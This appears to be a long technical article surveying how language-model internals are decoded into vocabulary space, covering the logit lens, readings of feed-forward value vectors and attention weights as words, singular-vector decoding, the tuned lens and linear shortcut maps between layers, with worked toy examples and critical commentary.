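An oddity in GPT-Neo's embeddings may be part of the reason. In the 125-million-parameter model, the token vectors have an average length of 11.4 and their mean has a length of 11, so most of each vector is a constant shared by all tokens. This constant doesn't affect the output probabilities, because it adds the same amount to every logit and the softmax cancels it. But each hidden state also starts with the constant in it, and as long as it stays there, decoding adds a fixed bonus to the same few tokens, whatever the text is about. Without normalisation,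 decoding this model's embeddings always gives the same token, while decoding GPT-2's nearly always gives the input token.

Nostalgebraist's remedy was to keep the model's last block as part of the readout. If $F_{\text{last}}$ is the update that this block computes, the reading at layer $l$ becomes

$$q_l = \text{softmax}\big(W \, \text{LayerNorm}(h_l + F_{\text{last}}(h_l))\big)$$

The hidden state skips the layers between $l$ and the last block, then passes through that block and the output head as usual, and nothing needs to be trained.

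This helps if the last block is the one that converts hidden states into the form the head can decode. In the first section's example of a rotated state, the middle layer held (−0.5, 1) instead of (1, 0.5), so the head wrongly ranked "dog" first. Suppose the model's last block does the rotation by adding $(y - x, -x - y)$ to any state $(x, y)$. It then adds (1.5, −0.5) to (−0.5, 1), which gives (1, 0.5), and "cat" comes first again. But if nine late layers each turn the state by 10 degrees, keeping only the last of them corrects 10 degrees out of 90.

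The change also makes the readings harder to interpret. The last block contributes to the prediction as well as converting it, so a good guess may come partly from that block. The block also receives states unlike those it received in training. Because it includes attention, a reading at one position now depends on the states at earlier positions, whereas the original lens decodes each position separately. An option described on PyPI avoids this last problem by keeping only the feed-forward part of the last block.

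According to nostalgebraist, the variant that includes the last block "dramatically helps with interpreting some models". Belrose and colleagues call it only partly successful on GPT-Neo. In their example from the 2.7-billion-parameter model, which has 32 layers, the guesses make no sense before layer 21 even with the last block included. They also kept the last block when they trained their own lens for GPT-Neo.

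## Reading feed-forward layers and weights as words, 2020 to 2022

The logit lens decodes a hidden state, which is the sum of everything the model has added so far. The unembedding can also decode a single addition, or part of the model's weights without running the model on any text. In December 2020, four months after nostalgebraist's post, *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) applied the unembedding to feed-forward layers, which hold about two thirds of a transformer's parameters.

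### A feed-forward layer as a weighted sum

A feed-forward layer multiplies its input $x$ by one matrix, applies a simple function $f$ to each of the resulting numbers, and multiplies these by a second matrix. The first matrix consists of key vectors $k_i$, and the second of an equal number of value vectors $v_i$. Leaving out the constant bias terms, the layer computes

$$\text{FFN}(x) = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i = \sum_i m_i v_i$$

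The activation $m_i$ is large when the input points in the direction of key $i$, and it sets how much of value vector $i$ the layer adds to the residual stream. Only the activations depend on the text. The smallest GPT-2 has 3,072 key-value pairs in each of its 12 layers. According to *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022), the transformer's inventors pointed out in 2017 that the layer can be seen as a key-value memory.

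Let $E$ be the unembedding, with one row $e_w$ per token. Because matrix multiplication is linear,

$$E\,\text{FFN}(x) = \sum_i m_i \,(E v_i)$$

Each $E v_i$ is a list with one score per token, and no input is needed to compute it. In the three-token model from the first section, the state (1, 0.5) received an update of (2, 0.5). Suppose the update came from a feed-forward layer with two value vectors, (1, 0) with an activation of 1.5 and (1, 1) with an activation of 0.5. The logits then add up as follows:

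| Term | "cat" | "dog" | "the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| State before the layer | 1 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| 1.5 × (1, 0) | 1.5 | 0 | −1.5 |
| 0.5 × (1, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Final logits | 3 | 1 | −4 |

The first value vector accounts for all the growth in "cat"'s lead over "dog". The second raises both words' scores by the same amount, so it doesn't change the odds between them.

Normalisation before the unembedding, which GPT-2 and most other models use, complicates this. We can subtract the mean and multiply by $\gamma$ for each term separately, and $\beta$ only adds a constant, but the division by $\sigma$ depends on the whole sum. *explaining the transformer circuits framework by example* says that layer normalisation fits into this kind of matrix algebra only "up to a variable scaling". For a single input, we can compute $\sigma$, divide every term by it, and get contributions that add up to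 the real logits. But we can't use these contributions to work out what the logits would be if one term were missing, because $\sigma$ would then be different.

For example, suppose the three-token model uses RMSNorm without learned weights. The final state (3, 1) has a root mean square of 2.24, so the first value vector contributes 1.5/2.24, or 0.67, to the logit of "cat". Without that vector, the state would be (1.5, 1), with a root mean square of 1.27. The logit of "cat" would fall from 1.34 to 1.18, a drop much smaller than 0.67. The logit of "dog" would rise from 0.45 to 0.78, even though the vector gives "dog" a score of zero.

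### Value vectors and the next word

Geva, Schuster and colleagues studied a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles, with 4,096 pairs of keys and values per layer. For each of ten random keys per layer, they collected the 25 beginnings of training sentences that most activated it, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key. In layers 1 to 9 the patterns were mostly shallow, such as text ending in "substitutes". In higher layers they more often concerned meaning, such as text about television shows.

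Then Geva and colleagues turned each value vector into a distribution over the vocabulary, $\text{softmax}(E v_i)$. They checked whether the top word of value vector $i$ was the word that came next in the text that most strongly activated key $i$. The two words almost never matched in layers 1 to 10. From layer 11 upwards the match rate rose quickly, but only to 3.5%.

The 3.5% match rate is thousands of times higher than the 0.0004% expected from picking words at random from the model's vocabulary of about 268,000, but random choice is a weak baseline. "The" makes up several percent of ordinary English text, so value vectors that merely favoured common words would also beat it easily. The examples in the paper are more convincing. One value vector has "part" as its top word, and "part" came next in 92% of the 50 texts that activated its key most, including one that ended in "owing in large".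 Another predicted "line" after texts such as "ship of the" and was right 84% of the time.

These examples come from the 100 value vectors with the most confident distributions, 97 of which were in layers 11 to 16. Even in this group, 54 vectors had a top word that did not follow any of their 50 texts.

Decoding the lower layers with the unembedding may have worked badly because it assumes that all layers share one encoding, an assumption that Geva and colleagues themselves call naive. They suggest that the lower layers may use a different space, which would be a case of representational drift. Alternatively, the lower layers' value vectors could be readable but not be predictions of the next word. The first explanation calls for a better decoder and the second for a different test, and the 2020 results can't distinguish between them.

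A layer's output also depends on more than its most readable value vectors. Between 10% and 50% of the value vectors were active for a typical input, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top word was not the top word of any of its value vectors. When a layer changed the top word in the residual stream, the new word was rarely the layer's own top word. Geva and colleagues guessed that the layer might "veto" the leading word, allowing another to replace it.

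### Concepts in the top 30 tokens

In a follow-up, *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) tested whether a value vector's top tokens have anything in common, rather than whether the vector predicts the next word. They sampled ten value vectors per layer from the same Wikipedia model, which they call WikiLM, and from the smallest GPT-2. Graduate students read the 30 highest-scoring tokens of each vector and marked any pattern that covered at least four of them. One GPT-2 vector, for example, had "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda", "burgers", "bar" and "sushi" near the top.

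The table shows the percentage of top tokens that fitted some pattern. For value vectors and whole outputs, it leaves out patterns made up of punctuation and very common words.

| Decoded vectors | WikiLM | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Value vectors | 55.1 | 36.7 |
| Random vectors with matching mean and spread | 22.7 | 16 |
| Whole feed-forward outputs | 19.7 | 11.8 |

These percentages are shares of the tokens in each list, so for GPT-2 about 11 of the 30 tokens in an average list fitted a pattern. The random vectors are a useful comparison because people find patterns in almost any list. In GPT-2, the random lists scored more than two fifths as high as the real ones. The gap is wider for patterns of meaning, which covered 24.9% of the tokens for GPT-2's value vectors and 4% for the random ones. However, the students found the task hard and spent an average of 8.5 minutes on each vector, so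 they may have missed patterns that need specialist knowledge.

Patterns appeared in every layer, including those where the 2020 test had found nothing. This makes it less likely that the lower layers are unreadable. A layer near the bottom may add a topic such as food or measurement long before the predicted word is determined.

The whole output of a layer was much harder to read than its parts. In both models, the ten longest weighted value vectors typically made up only about 5% of the summed lengths of all the weighted value vectors in the layer. Knowing what each of those ten promotes would therefore leave most of the layer's activity unexplained.

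Geva and colleagues also checked whether ignoring normalisation had distorted the lists. In GPT-2, the top 30 tokens with and without normalisation overlapped by 64.5%, counting shared tokens as a fraction of all the tokens in either list, which means 23 or 24 tokens in common. But the check normalises each value vector alone, so it does not test the effect of $\sigma$, which in the running model depends on everything else in the sum.

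In the 2022 paper, Geva and colleagues also returned to the idea of a veto, using the 24-layer GPT-2. For each of 2,000 texts, they looked for a layer that moved the model's eventual answer into first place for good, and one that pushed a leading token down the ranking. The ten largest terms gave the eventual answer an average score of 1.3 and a maximum of 8.5, but gave the losing token an average of only 0.1, with positive and negative scores of about equal size. They concluded that feed-forward layers mostly work by promoting tokens, and that leading tokens lose their place because others overtake them.

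Promotion is harder to separate from elimination than this suggests, because probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Geva and colleagues write that a positive score increases a token's probability and a negative one decreases it, but in the three-token example the layer adds 0.5 to the logit of "dog" and the probability of "dog" still falls from 0.36 to 0.12. The finding is about which tokens receive large scores in absolute terms.

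Researchers still study value vectors as units of meaning. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares them with the output of sparse autoencoders, a newer method that trains a separate network to break a model's internal states into features.

### Turning value vectors up

If a value vector promotes a topic, raising its activation should bring more of that topic into the text. Geva and colleagues spent less than five minutes picking ten GPT-2 value vectors with top tokens such as "safe" and "thank". They then fixed the activations of all ten at 3, a high value, while the model continued 1,225 prompts that tend to produce toxic text. An automatic classifier scored the results:

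| Method | Toxic continuations (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 unchanged | 58.5 | 21.7 |
| Ten vectors picked by hand | 30.8 | 25.3 |
| Ten random vectors with non-toxic top tokens | 52.7 | 23.8 |
| Self-debiasing, an earlier method | 37.2 | 23.9 |
| Blocking a list of words | 46.9 | not given |

In the third row, which serves as a control, turning up any ten harmless vectors barely helps, so the content of the hand-picked ones matters. The hand-picked vectors also damaged the model's predictions the most, as measured by perplexity. The experiment is good evidence that the decoded tokens predict what a vector does when someone forces it on. It doesn't test whether GPT-2 itself uses those vectors to keep its text polite.

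A second application used the value vectors to decide when WikiLM could stop early. Geva and colleagues grouped similar value vectors into clusters and recorded which clusters were active when a prediction became final. Stopping on this signal gave the full model's answer 94.1% of the time and saved 20% of the layers. Classifiers trained on the hidden states did about as well (94.4% and 18.8%). The cluster-based rule doesn't use the decoded words, so its success doesn't support any particular reading of them.

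### Attention weights as tables of tokens

*Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (Dar, Geva and colleagues, 2022) extended the projection to nearly all of a transformer's weights, including those of the attention heads. A head weights the earlier positions and copies information from them. Elhage and colleagues had described each of these operations with one matrix. With hidden states as row vectors, the product $x_a W_{QK}\, x_b^T$ determines how much position $a$ attends to position $b$, and the head copies $x_b W_{VO}$ from $b$.

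Let $E$ now have one column per token, so that $xE$ is the decoded hidden state, and let $E'$ be a matrix for which $EE'$ is the identity. Inserting $EE'$ changes nothing, so

$$x\,W_{VO}\,E = (xE)\,(E'\,W_{VO}\,E)$$

The matrix in the second pair of brackets has one row and one column for every token. It maps scores over the vocabulary to new scores, and a large entry means that one token in the input raises the score of another in the output. For GPT-2, this matrix has about 2.5 billion entries for each head. The same step turns $W_{QK}$ into a table of which tokens attend to which. Feed-forward keys become lists of tokens, much like the value vectors.

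In practice, Dar and colleagues replaced $E'$ with the transpose $E^T$, because people can only read the largest entries, and those given by an exact inverse represented the original vector poorly. But $EE^T$ is not the identity, so the equation no longer holds exactly.

The table can be misleading when token vectors overlap, as they do in the three-token model. Suppose a head moves the first number of a vector into second place and discards the rest. It turns "cat", (1, 0), into "dog", (0, 1), and the table correctly has an entry of 1 from "cat" to "dog". But it turns "the", (−1, −1), into (0, −1), whose dot product with the vector for "the" is also 1, so the head wrongly appears to copy "the" as well. GPT-2 medium has 50,257 token vectors in 1,024 dimensions, so many of them have to overlap.

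The tables also rest on a stronger assumption than those of Elhage and colleagues, who studied models with at most two attention layers and no feed-forward layers. In the first layer of such a model, a head reads token embeddings directly. A head in layer 15 reads hidden states that 14 layers have altered, so its table is meaningful only if those states can still be read as tokens.

Dar and colleagues give examples from a few hand-picked heads of the 384 in GPT-2 medium. Their tables pair tokens by relations such as geography, gender and parts of words. The examples of feed-forward keys and values are also selected, from the roughly 5% of key-value pairs that share at least 15 of their top 100 tokens.

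Dar and colleagues ran a better test using fine-tuning. They trained the top three layers of the smallest GPT-2 to judge film reviews, subtracted the old weights from the new ones and decoded the difference. Words such as "amazing", "masterpiece" and "incompetence" often appeared for the weights that read from the residual stream, but not for the feed-forward values and attention output weights that write to it. One would expect the reverse, since the unembedding is made to decode what layers write. This may be because the fine-tuned model had a new classifier in place of its output head, so writing words to the residual stream would not have helped it classify reviews.

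### Comparing models through their vocabulary

Two models trained from different random starting points usually arrange their hidden dimensions differently, so comparing their raw weights number by number is useless. If the models share a vocabulary, their decoded weights have the same coordinates and can be compared. Dar and colleagues decoded the weights of pairs of BERT models that differed only in their random starting points, measured the correlations between layers, and matched each layer of one model to a layer of the other. Most layers matched the layer with the same number in the other model. When they compared the raw weights instead, the matching looked random.

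This is perhaps the strongest result in the paper because it needs no human judgement about lists of words. It holds even though BERT's output head has an extra hidden layer, which the theory doesn't allow for. The result shows that token vectors are good reference points for comparing two models, though they could be so even if the models didn't compute in terms of tokens.

The other cross-model test was less successful. Dar and colleagues decoded hidden states from the 24-layer GPT-2 into token scores, converted the scores into the 12-layer model's hidden dimensions, and fed the result to the three layers of that model that had been trained on film reviews. They did not train the combined model. It classified about 70% of reviews correctly in three of 11 attempts, and did no better than guessing (50%) in the other eight.

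### Singular vectors

Each value vector belongs to a single neuron, and neurons may not be the natural units. Millidge and Black (2022) proposed decoding directions that combine many neurons. The singular value decomposition writes any matrix as

$$M = \sum_i s_i\, u_i\, w_i^T$$

where the $u_i$ are at right angles to each other, as are the $w_i$, and the terms with the largest $s_i$ have the strongest effect. Millidge and Black decoded the vectors on the side that faces the residual stream. In the later layers of GPT-2 medium, they judged 70% to 80% of the top 50 directions to be clearly interpretable. The share fell towards the bottom of the model, and by about layer 5 most directions were unreadable, though a few were still clear. When GPT-3 did the labelling, it found a meaning for roughly 40% to 50% of directions even in the earliest feed-forward layers, but Millidge and Black warn that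 it tended to find too many. Random matrices gave nothing readable. Removing a direction whose top tokens concerned fire lowered the probability of "fire" more than removing other directions did, though a single removal was rarely enough to change the model's behaviour.

When two singular values are nearly equal, a small change in the weights can mix their directions, so a coherent list of words may partly depend on an arbitrary choice between equally good decompositions. Later papers have still taken up the approach. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) cites it for the observation that singular vectors of a transformer's weights are often interpretable. *Beyond Components* uses singular directions to look for separate computations within a single attention head, and *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* presents them as an alternative that needs less compute than training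 a second network.

### The same dictionary, applied to parts

All of this work uses the unembedding to translate between vectors and words, as the logit lens does, without training anything. Decoding individual components lets researchers trace a change in the prediction to a particular layer, head or neuron. Decoding weights also lets them search a whole model for a topic without running it, although the result can't show how the model processes any particular text.

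The debt to the forum post is less clear from the citations. The 2020 paper cites no source for the projection, and its references include neither the post nor Kao and colleagues' work on BERT. It cites a paper by Xu, Xiong and colleagues, but not their one on decoding translation layers. The 2020 paper even decodes the residual stream, and reports that about a third of the model's final predictions are already the top prediction in the lowest few layers. In 2022 Geva and colleagues credited their own earlier paper for the projection, and Elhage and colleagues for the view of the residual stream as a flow of information.

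Dar and colleagues also credit Geva's papers for the projection. The December 2023 version of their paper cites nostalgebraist in a footnote as the originator of the residual stream view. Only Millidge and Black, who also published on a forum, credit the logit lens with the idea of decoding with the unembedding partway through a model.

### Readable tokens and the work a vector does

A value vector's token scores measure its direct effect on the output, leaving out any effect it has through later layers. For a vector in the last layer, the direct effect is nearly the whole effect. But a vector added in layer 3 of 24 passes through 21 later layers, and any of them can use it for something unrelated to its top tokens. Elhage and colleagues found that token vectors leave much of the residual stream free, so part of the vector may lie in directions that don't affect its token scores.

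In the upper layers of both models in the 2022 paper, a small group of value vectors strongly promotes rare, unlikely tokens. Geva and colleagues think that these vectors help to carry a finished prediction through the last layers without changing its top tokens. This is nearly the opposite of what a literal reading would suggest, which is that they steer the model towards strange words.

A value vector's effect also depends on the sign of its activation. WikiLM's activations are never negative, but GPT-2's can be, and negative ones sometimes appear among the ten largest terms in a layer. When the activation is negative, the layer subtracts the value vector and most strongly suppresses the tokens at the top of that vector's list. The list is the same whatever the sign, so the weights alone can't show whether the layer is promoting those tokens or suppressing them.

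## The tuned lens and the linear shortcut, March 2023

The methods in the previous section apply the unembedding unchanged, as the logit lens does. This works fairly well on GPT-2, but on GPT-Neo it gives mostly nonsense, and on BLOOM and OPT 125M it often returns the input token. In the same week of March 2023, two groups proposed putting a learned linear map in front of the frozen output head to fix this. Belrose and colleagues trained their map to reproduce the model's final probabilities and called the result the tuned lens. Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023), in *Jump to Conclusions*, fitted theirs to reproduce the final hidden state. Xu and colleagues had put such a map in front of a translation model's classifier in 2020, but trained it on human translations.

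### Replacing zero with a constant

Belrose and colleagues start from the logit lens and change it in two steps. The final hidden state is any earlier state plus all the updates that come after it, so in a model with $L$ layers the logits are

$$z = W\,\text{LayerNorm}\Big(h_l + \sum_{j=l}^{L-1} F_j(h_j)\Big)$$

where $W$ is the unembedding. The logit lens sets the sum to zero:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_l) = W\,\text{LayerNorm}(h_l)$$

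Zero is a poor substitute for the missing updates if they are far from zero on average. During training, the output head only ever received states that included those updates, so it may have come to rely on their average. The first step is therefore to replace the sum with a vector $b_l$, which is learned separately for each layer but is the same for every text:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_l + b_l)$$

In the three-token model from the first section, the intermediate state was (1, 0.5), and the head gave "cat" 0.59 and "dog" 0.36. Suppose every state at that layer contains an extra (0, 2), which the later layers always remove. The state is then (1, 2.5), and the head gives "dog" 0.82 and "cat" 0.18. The extra vector raises the probability of "dog" in every text. Setting $b_l$ to (0, −2) removes it and restores the original probabilities.

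The constant $b_l$ is learned for its effect on the predictions, so it needn't equal the average of the later updates, though that average is a natural first guess.

### How much the logit lens favours certain tokens

An error of this kind should show up as a preference for the same tokens everywhere. To measure it, Belrose and colleagues averaged the probability of each token $v$ over a large set of texts, once for the model's final predictions and once for the readings at layer $l$. If $\bar{p}(v)$ and $\bar{q}_l(v)$ are the two averages, the bias of the readings is

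$$D_{KL}(\bar{p} \,\|\, \bar{q}_l) = \sum_v \bar{p}(v) \log_2 \frac{\bar{p}(v)}{\bar{q}_l(v)}$$

For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens had a bias of about 4 to 5 bits at most layers, even with the model's last block included in the readout. By the same measure, the final predictions of Pythia 160M differ from those of Pythia 12B, a model 75 times as large, by only 0.0068 bits. The tuned lens had a much lower bias than the logit lens.

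Averaging two sets of predictions can only make them look more alike. A bias of 4 to 5 bits therefore means that the individual readings differ from the final predictions by at least that much on average. But a small bias doesn't mean that the individual readings are close to the final predictions. A readout that ignored the text and always gave each token its overall average probability would be useless despite having no bias.

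Belrose and colleagues also object to bias because they want to treat the series of readings as a belief that changes as evidence comes in, and a rational belief shouldn't change in a predictable direction. If a forecaster's estimates always rise by ten points overnight, anyone who notices can profit by betting against today's estimate. One could bet against the logit lens in the same way on the tokens it always rates too low.

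A network's layers need not behave like a rational forecaster, so a biased reading might accurately describe an intermediate state. A stronger argument for the correction seems to be that removing a vector that is the same for every text loses no information about any particular text.

### Drift, and why a constant isn't enough

The second step deals with representational drift. Belrose and colleagues examined the covariance matrix of the hidden states at each layer, which shows how much each coordinate varies and which coordinates vary together. In Pythia 12B, an early layer introduces two outlier dimensions, coordinates that vary so much more than the rest that they dominate the matrix. If the output head depends on such a coordinate being present or absent, it may incorrectly decode layers that differ from the last one in this respect.

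Even when Belrose and colleagues left out the outlier dimensions, the covariance matrices of hidden states became less similar as the number of layers between them grew. The final layer's matrix often differed sharply from those just before it. This is particularly bad for direct decoding, because the head was trained only on the final layer.

A constant can't repair this, since adding the same vector to every state leaves their covariance exactly as it was. Multiplying each state by a matrix $A$ changes the covariance from $\Sigma$ to $A \Sigma A^T$. The second step therefore adds a learned matrix for each layer, which gives the tuned lens:

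$$\text{TunedLens}_l(h_l) = \text{LogitLens}(A_l h_l + b_l)$$

The pair $(A_l, b_l)$ is the translator for layer $l$. According to the documentation of the accompanying software, *Tuned Lens*, translators are necessary because representations may be "rotated, shifted, or stretched" between layers. The matrix $A_l$ corrects for rotation and stretching, and the constant $b_l$ for shifts.

Because normalisation comes after the translator, the constant can also make a reading less confident, which is often appropriate for an early layer. Suppose the three-token model applies RMSNorm before its unembedding and has a third coordinate that none of the token vectors use. The state (1, 0.5, 0) then gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.31 and 0.01. Halving the state doesn't change them, because normalisation restores its length. But adding the constant (0, 0, 2) puts most of the normalised length in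 the unused coordinate, and the probabilities become 0.54, 0.37 and 0.08.

### Training against the model's own output

Let $p$ be the model's final distribution for some token position. The translator for layer $l$ minimises the average of

$$D_{KL}\big(p \,\|\, \text{softmax}(\text{TunedLens}_l(h_l))\big)$$

over a large number of positions. If $q$ is the tuned lens distribution, this divergence equals $-\sum_v p_v \ln q_v$ minus the entropy of $p$. The translator can't affect the entropy, so it is really minimising the first term, which is the ordinary loss of a language model with the model's own probabilities in place of the true next token. FastBERT had already used this kind of target in 2020.

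According to Belrose and colleagues, this target does not reward the translators for learning anything beyond what the model has learned. They cite Hewitt and Liang on the problem this avoids.

The argument holds for the finished model but is weaker for an individual layer. Training a translator to match the final prediction keeps it from adding knowledge that the model lacks altogether, but it can still learn to work out something that the model itself works out only in later layers. Suppose a hidden state at layer 5 contains two facts that the model doesn't combine until layer 40. If a linear map can combine them, the translator for layer 5 will learn to do so, because this brings its output closer to the final prediction.

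Each translator starts as the identity, with $A_l = I$ and $b_l = 0, so the tuned lens begins as the logit lens. Training takes 250 steps of $2^{18}$ (262,144) tokens each, or about 65.5 million tokens in total. It needs no labels, since the targets come from the model itself. Belrose and colleagues could train all of a model's translators in under an hour on one machine with eight A40 graphics processors. They also released trained lenses for the most common open models so that most users wouldn't have to train their own.

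### A translator or a new output head

Belrose and colleagues' translators need far fewer weights than Alain and Bengio's approach of training a new output head for each layer. For the largest GPT-2, a new head has 50,257 × 1,600, or about 80.4 million, weights. A translator has a matrix of 1,600 × 1,600, or 2.56 million, weights and a constant with 1,600 more. Translators for all 48 layers have about 123 million weights, or 8% of the model's size, while new heads would have about 3.9 billion, or two and a half times the model's size.

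A new head is larger than a translator by a factor of the vocabulary size divided by the width of the hidden state, which is about 31 here. BLOOM has a vocabulary of more than 250,000 tokens, and its 560-million-parameter version has a hidden state of width 1,024, so a new head would be about 245 times as large as a translator. The translator's advantage shrinks in wider models. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and a width of 5,000, the factor would be ten.

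Belrose and colleagues report that a new head also needed considerably more training steps and larger batches than a translator, and often ended with a worse perplexity. A new head can represent roughly the same readings as a translator followed by the old head, and many others. Its worse results are probably due to the difficulty of training so many weights rather than a limit on what the head could express.

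### Perplexity across models

Belrose and colleagues ran their main test on Pythia, a family of models that EleutherAI trained for this kind of research, and on the larger GPT-NeoX-20B. They decoded every layer with both lenses and measured the perplexity of the resulting predictions on real text. The tuned lens had lower perplexity at every layer of every model tested. Its perplexity curves across layers were also more alike from one model to the next, whereas those of the logit lens varied considerably between models with nearly the same design.

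The same comparison on GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT also favoured the tuned lens. The comparison left out the OPT model with 350 million parameters because the derivation above doesn't fit a model that normalises each block's output rather than its input.

On BLOOM, the tuned lens did substantially better than the logit lens, both with and without the extension that nostalgebraist had introduced for GPT-Neo, which includes the model's last block in the lens. A translator therefore adds something that the last block can't supply. The tuned lens also corrects the readings on BLOOM 560M and OPT 125M in which the logit lens returns the input token. Its matrix can remove the input token from the reading, provided that the input token and the prediction mostly occupy different directions in the hidden state. Subtracting a constant couldn't do this, because the input token changes from one position to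 the next.

People can also interpret the tuned lens's readings. When Belrose and colleagues ran Pythia 12B on the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities*, the readings became very confident at early layers once the model had read "It was the best of times". They take this as a sign that the model has partly memorised the passage.

A readout with 2.56 million trained weights per layer should predict better than one with none, so lower perplexity alone doesn't show that the tuned lens represents the model more accurately. Perplexity also measures how well the readings predict the actual text, while the translators were trained to match the model's output.

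An experiment in the paper's appendix supports the idea of gradual refinement without using a lens. Belrose and colleagues repeated Jastrzębski and colleagues' measurement on Pythia 6.9B, comparing each layer's update with the gradient of the loss. At every layer the cosine between the two was negative at least 95% of the time, so the updates point, on the whole, towards a better prediction. The cosines are small, never larger than 0.05 in size, or an angle of at most 93 degrees. But each vector covers a whole sequence and has 8,388,608 numbers, and nearly all the measured cosines were below −0.0006, a level that only one in twenty pairs of random vectors of that length fell below.

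### Using a translator on another layer or another model

If hidden states drift gradually, a translator trained for one layer should also work fairly well on neighbouring layers. Belrose and colleagues tested this on Pythia 12B. They defined the transfer penalty from layer $l$ to layer $m$ as the increase in loss when the translator for layer $l$ is applied to the states of layer $m$. The penalties were quite low, especially between nearby layers.

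The penalty also tended to be higher when the covariance matrices of the two layers were less similar, with a rank correlation of −0.78 between similarity and penalty. (A value of −1 would mean that one falls whenever the other rises.) This is good evidence that the covariance measurements captured something that matters for decoding.

Translators transferred worse from layers with outlier dimensions to layers without them than in the opposite direction. One possible reason is that a translator trained on a layer with outliers learns to use them, for instance as a source of a constant, and the new layer doesn't have them.

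Belrose and colleagues also tested the tuned lens on a fine-tuned model, Vicuna 13B, which is a chat model made by training LLaMA 13B further on conversations. They placed the translators they had trained for LLaMA in front of Vicuna's own output head and compared this lens with one trained on Vicuna directly. The two lenses were about equally good on a set of conversations. On general web text, the LLaMA lens was at worst 0.3 bits per byte further from Vicuna's final prediction than the Vicuna lens was. A token of English text is about four bytes long, so this is roughly one bit per token, which isn't negligible, but the LLaMA lens still came much closer to Vicuna's output than the logit lens did.

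Belrose and colleagues must have added this test in a revision, since Vicuna was released on 30 March 2023, about two weeks after their paper. The result suggests that fine-tuning for chat changes the hidden states only a little, at least in the directions that the translators use. Someone who fine-tunes a model can therefore often keep using the lens made for the original.

### A linear shortcut between layers

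Yom Din and colleagues started from a slightly different question. They wanted to know how well a single matrix can stand in for all the layers between two points of a transformer. For a source layer $l$ and any later layer $m$, they collected pairs of hidden states from the same token position and chose the matrix that minimises the squared error:

$$A_{m,l} = \arg\min_A \sum_s \lVert A\,h_l^{(s)} - h_m^{(s)} \rVert^2$$

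This is ordinary linear regression without a constant term. When $m$ is the last layer, the model's own output head turns the result into a prediction. The baseline uses $h_l$ unchanged in place of $h_m$, which is the logit lens when $m$ is the last layer.

"Jump to Conclusions" used the 48-layer GPT-2 and the 24-layer BERT. The training data were 9,000 sentences from Wikipedia, with one randomly chosen position in each, so the regression had 9,000 pairs of states to fit, compared with about 65 million token positions for the tuned lens. Each row of the GPT-2 matrix has 1,600 coefficients, so there were fewer than six examples per coefficient. The maps would probably have done better with more data.

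For BERT, they hid the word at the chosen position before running the model. This avoids the problem in Kao and colleagues' study, where the input already showed the word that the head recovered.

The first measure of success was $r^2$, averaged over the coordinates of the hidden state. It is 1 for a perfect fit, 0 for a map no better than always guessing the average, and negative for a worse one. The learned maps scored higher than the unchanged states throughout both networks. For most pairs of layers in BERT, the unchanged earlier state failed completely as a substitute for the later one.

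Yom Din and colleagues tested the predictions by checking whether the top token of each reading was among the model's own top $k$ tokens at the last layer. They call the share of successes Precision@k. They also measured the surprisal of each reading's top token, which is the negative logarithm of the model's final probability for that token. In the three-token example, the reading at the intermediate state ranks "cat" first. The model's final probability for "cat" is 0.88, so the surprisal is 0.13 nats. If the reading had ranked "dog" first, the surprisal would have been 2.13 nats.

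In the early layers of GPT-2, the top token of the mapped state was also the model's final top token 28% to 45% of the time. It was among the final top five 52% to 74% of the time and among the top ten 62% to 82%. The rate of top-token matches, called Precision@1, was more than 20 percentage points higher with the map than with direct decoding at nearly every layer up to the 44th. The map also had lower surprisal.

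Yom Din and colleagues conclude that early hidden states often approximate the final prediction accurately. But some of this accuracy must come from the map itself, as it did when Xu and colleagues probed the embeddings.

The contrast was even greater in BERT. In the first ten layers, direct decoding had close to zero precision for every $k$, while the learned map's precision ranged from 8% to 52%, depending on the layer and on $k$. Across most layers, the map raised Precision@1 by more than 17 points. This BERT is the same size as the one that Kao and colleagues had found unusually hard to decode.

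One of their examples is the sentence "Aldridge had shoulder surgery in", with the next word hidden. These are the top five words at three depths:

| Layer | Direct decoding | Learned map |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | fellowship, employment, agreement, "ostal", "com" | time, it, her, them, work |
| 12 | cyclist, emergencies, seniors, cycling, Pennsylvania | 2009, 2008, 2010, 2006, 2007 |
| 24 (last) | September, November, December, August, July | the same |

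At layer 12, the learned map gives years, while the model's final predictions are months. Precision@5 scores this as a failure because 2009 isn't among the last layer's top five words, although a year is a good guess. So Yom Din and colleagues also read the top five words at every layer for 50 sentences and judged whether each word fitted grammatically. With the learned map, 85.4% of the words fitted, compared with 52.8% for direct decoding. Grammatical fit is a lenient standard, and it doesn't show that the words were BERT's own candidates at that layer.

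Because the maps can connect any two layers, they can also replace blocks in the middle of the network. In one experiment with the 24-layer GPT-2, Yom Din and colleagues ran some blocks normally and jumped over others with a matrix. Some of these combinations agreed with the full model more often than a single jump from an early layer to the end. The researchers also replaced individual parts of the blocks with linear maps. Replacing attention did the least damage, which seems odd at first because only attention brings in information from other positions, and a map on a single position can't do that.

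### Matching the final state or the final probabilities

The translators and the regression maps have matrices of the same size and use the same frozen head. They are fitted to different targets, so their readings can differ even with unlimited data.

An intermediate state doesn't determine the final one, because attention in the later layers brings in information from other positions. Suppose that in the three-token model, without normalisation, one intermediate state leads to a final state of (6, 0) half the time and (0, 1) the other half. Regression minimises the squared error by predicting the average of the two states, (3, 0.5). The KL loss is lowest when the reading equals the average of the two probability distributions.

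| | "cat" | "dog" | "the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| First final state, (6, 0) | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.000 |
| Second final state, (0, 1) | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| Regression's reading, (3, 0.5) | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.001 |
| Best reading under the KL loss, (1.08, 0.46) | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.05 |

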